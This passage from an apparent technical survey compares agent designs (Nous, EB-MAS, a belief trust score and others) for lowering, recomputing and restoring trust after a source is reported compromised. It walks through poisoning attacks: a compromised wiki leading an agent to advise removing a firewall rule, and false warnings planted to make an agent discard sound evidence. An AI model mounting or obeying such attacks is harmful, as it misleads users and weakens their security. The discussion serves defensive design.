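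Dividing by risk lets an agent use a doubtful wiki for some purposes and not others, as discussed earlier. Suppose the wiki's score is 0.19 and trust in the plan is 0.9. If removing the firewall rule has a risk of 0.9, the ratio is 0.19 and the system blocks it. If telling the user that 4.2 fixes the flaw has a risk of 0.1, the ratio is 1.7 and the system allows it. But if that answer is false, the user may rely on it and remove the rule anyway. Shi and colleagues' risk measure can miss this harm because it is based on how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to reverse and how widely its effects spread, and a false answer can score low on all three.

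### What each design can do after a warning

An agent that learns on Tuesday that the wiki page it read on Monday may have been compromised needs to lower its trust in the wiki, recompute the conclusions that relied on it, and restore trust later if the warning proves false or the maintainers repair the site. The table compares what each design provides for these three tasks.

| Design | Lower trust | Recompute old conclusions | Restore trust |
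|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage use of track records | As errors enter the record | No | As good answers enter the record |
| Nous | For new claims, if someone changes the score | No such step, but the log holds most of what it needs | For new claims, if someone changes the score |
| Propose, verify and commit | Through the source's reliability score | No rollback, but stored origins could identify affected beliefs | Can verify a claim on hold before using it |
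| Belief trust score | For the next action | No | For the next action |

The published rules leave all three to the model's judgement.

The missing step would be fairly easy to add to Nous. Dividing the odds after each logged update by the odds before it gives the update's likelihood ratio, so a program could find the wiki's ratio of 19 and replace it with 1.5. If the release notes also supported the fix, this would lower the credence from 0.99 to 0.93, as in the earlier example. If the warning turned out to be false, the program could restore the original ratio. But it would need to identify which entries came from the wiki, and Singh's log has a field for the supporting text but not for its source.

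This would correct the belief about the fix, but not the advice that depended on it. Nous updates each fact separately, so lowering its credence that the fix works with default settings wouldn't change a stored note that the user can remove the firewall rule. Links like those in Doyle's system and PACMI would pass the change on to the note. EB-MAS is the closest of the four to a complete design because it already stores beliefs' origins and the dependencies between them. But Li and colleagues use these records to decide what to store, and don't describe going back to undo what was stored.

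An agent that can reopen old conclusions also has to decide whose warnings it will act on. Otherwise an attacker who can't get a false claim about 4.2 past the provenance cap could post a false warning that the release notes are compromised, and the agent would discard its best remaining evidence. Capping warnings by provenance would prevent this, but it would also hold back true warnings from strangers, just as Nous held back true corrections. A reasonable compromise is to let an unverified warning pause any action that is hard to reverse, such as removing the firewall rule, while the agent changes its stored credences only as far as the warning's reliability justifies.
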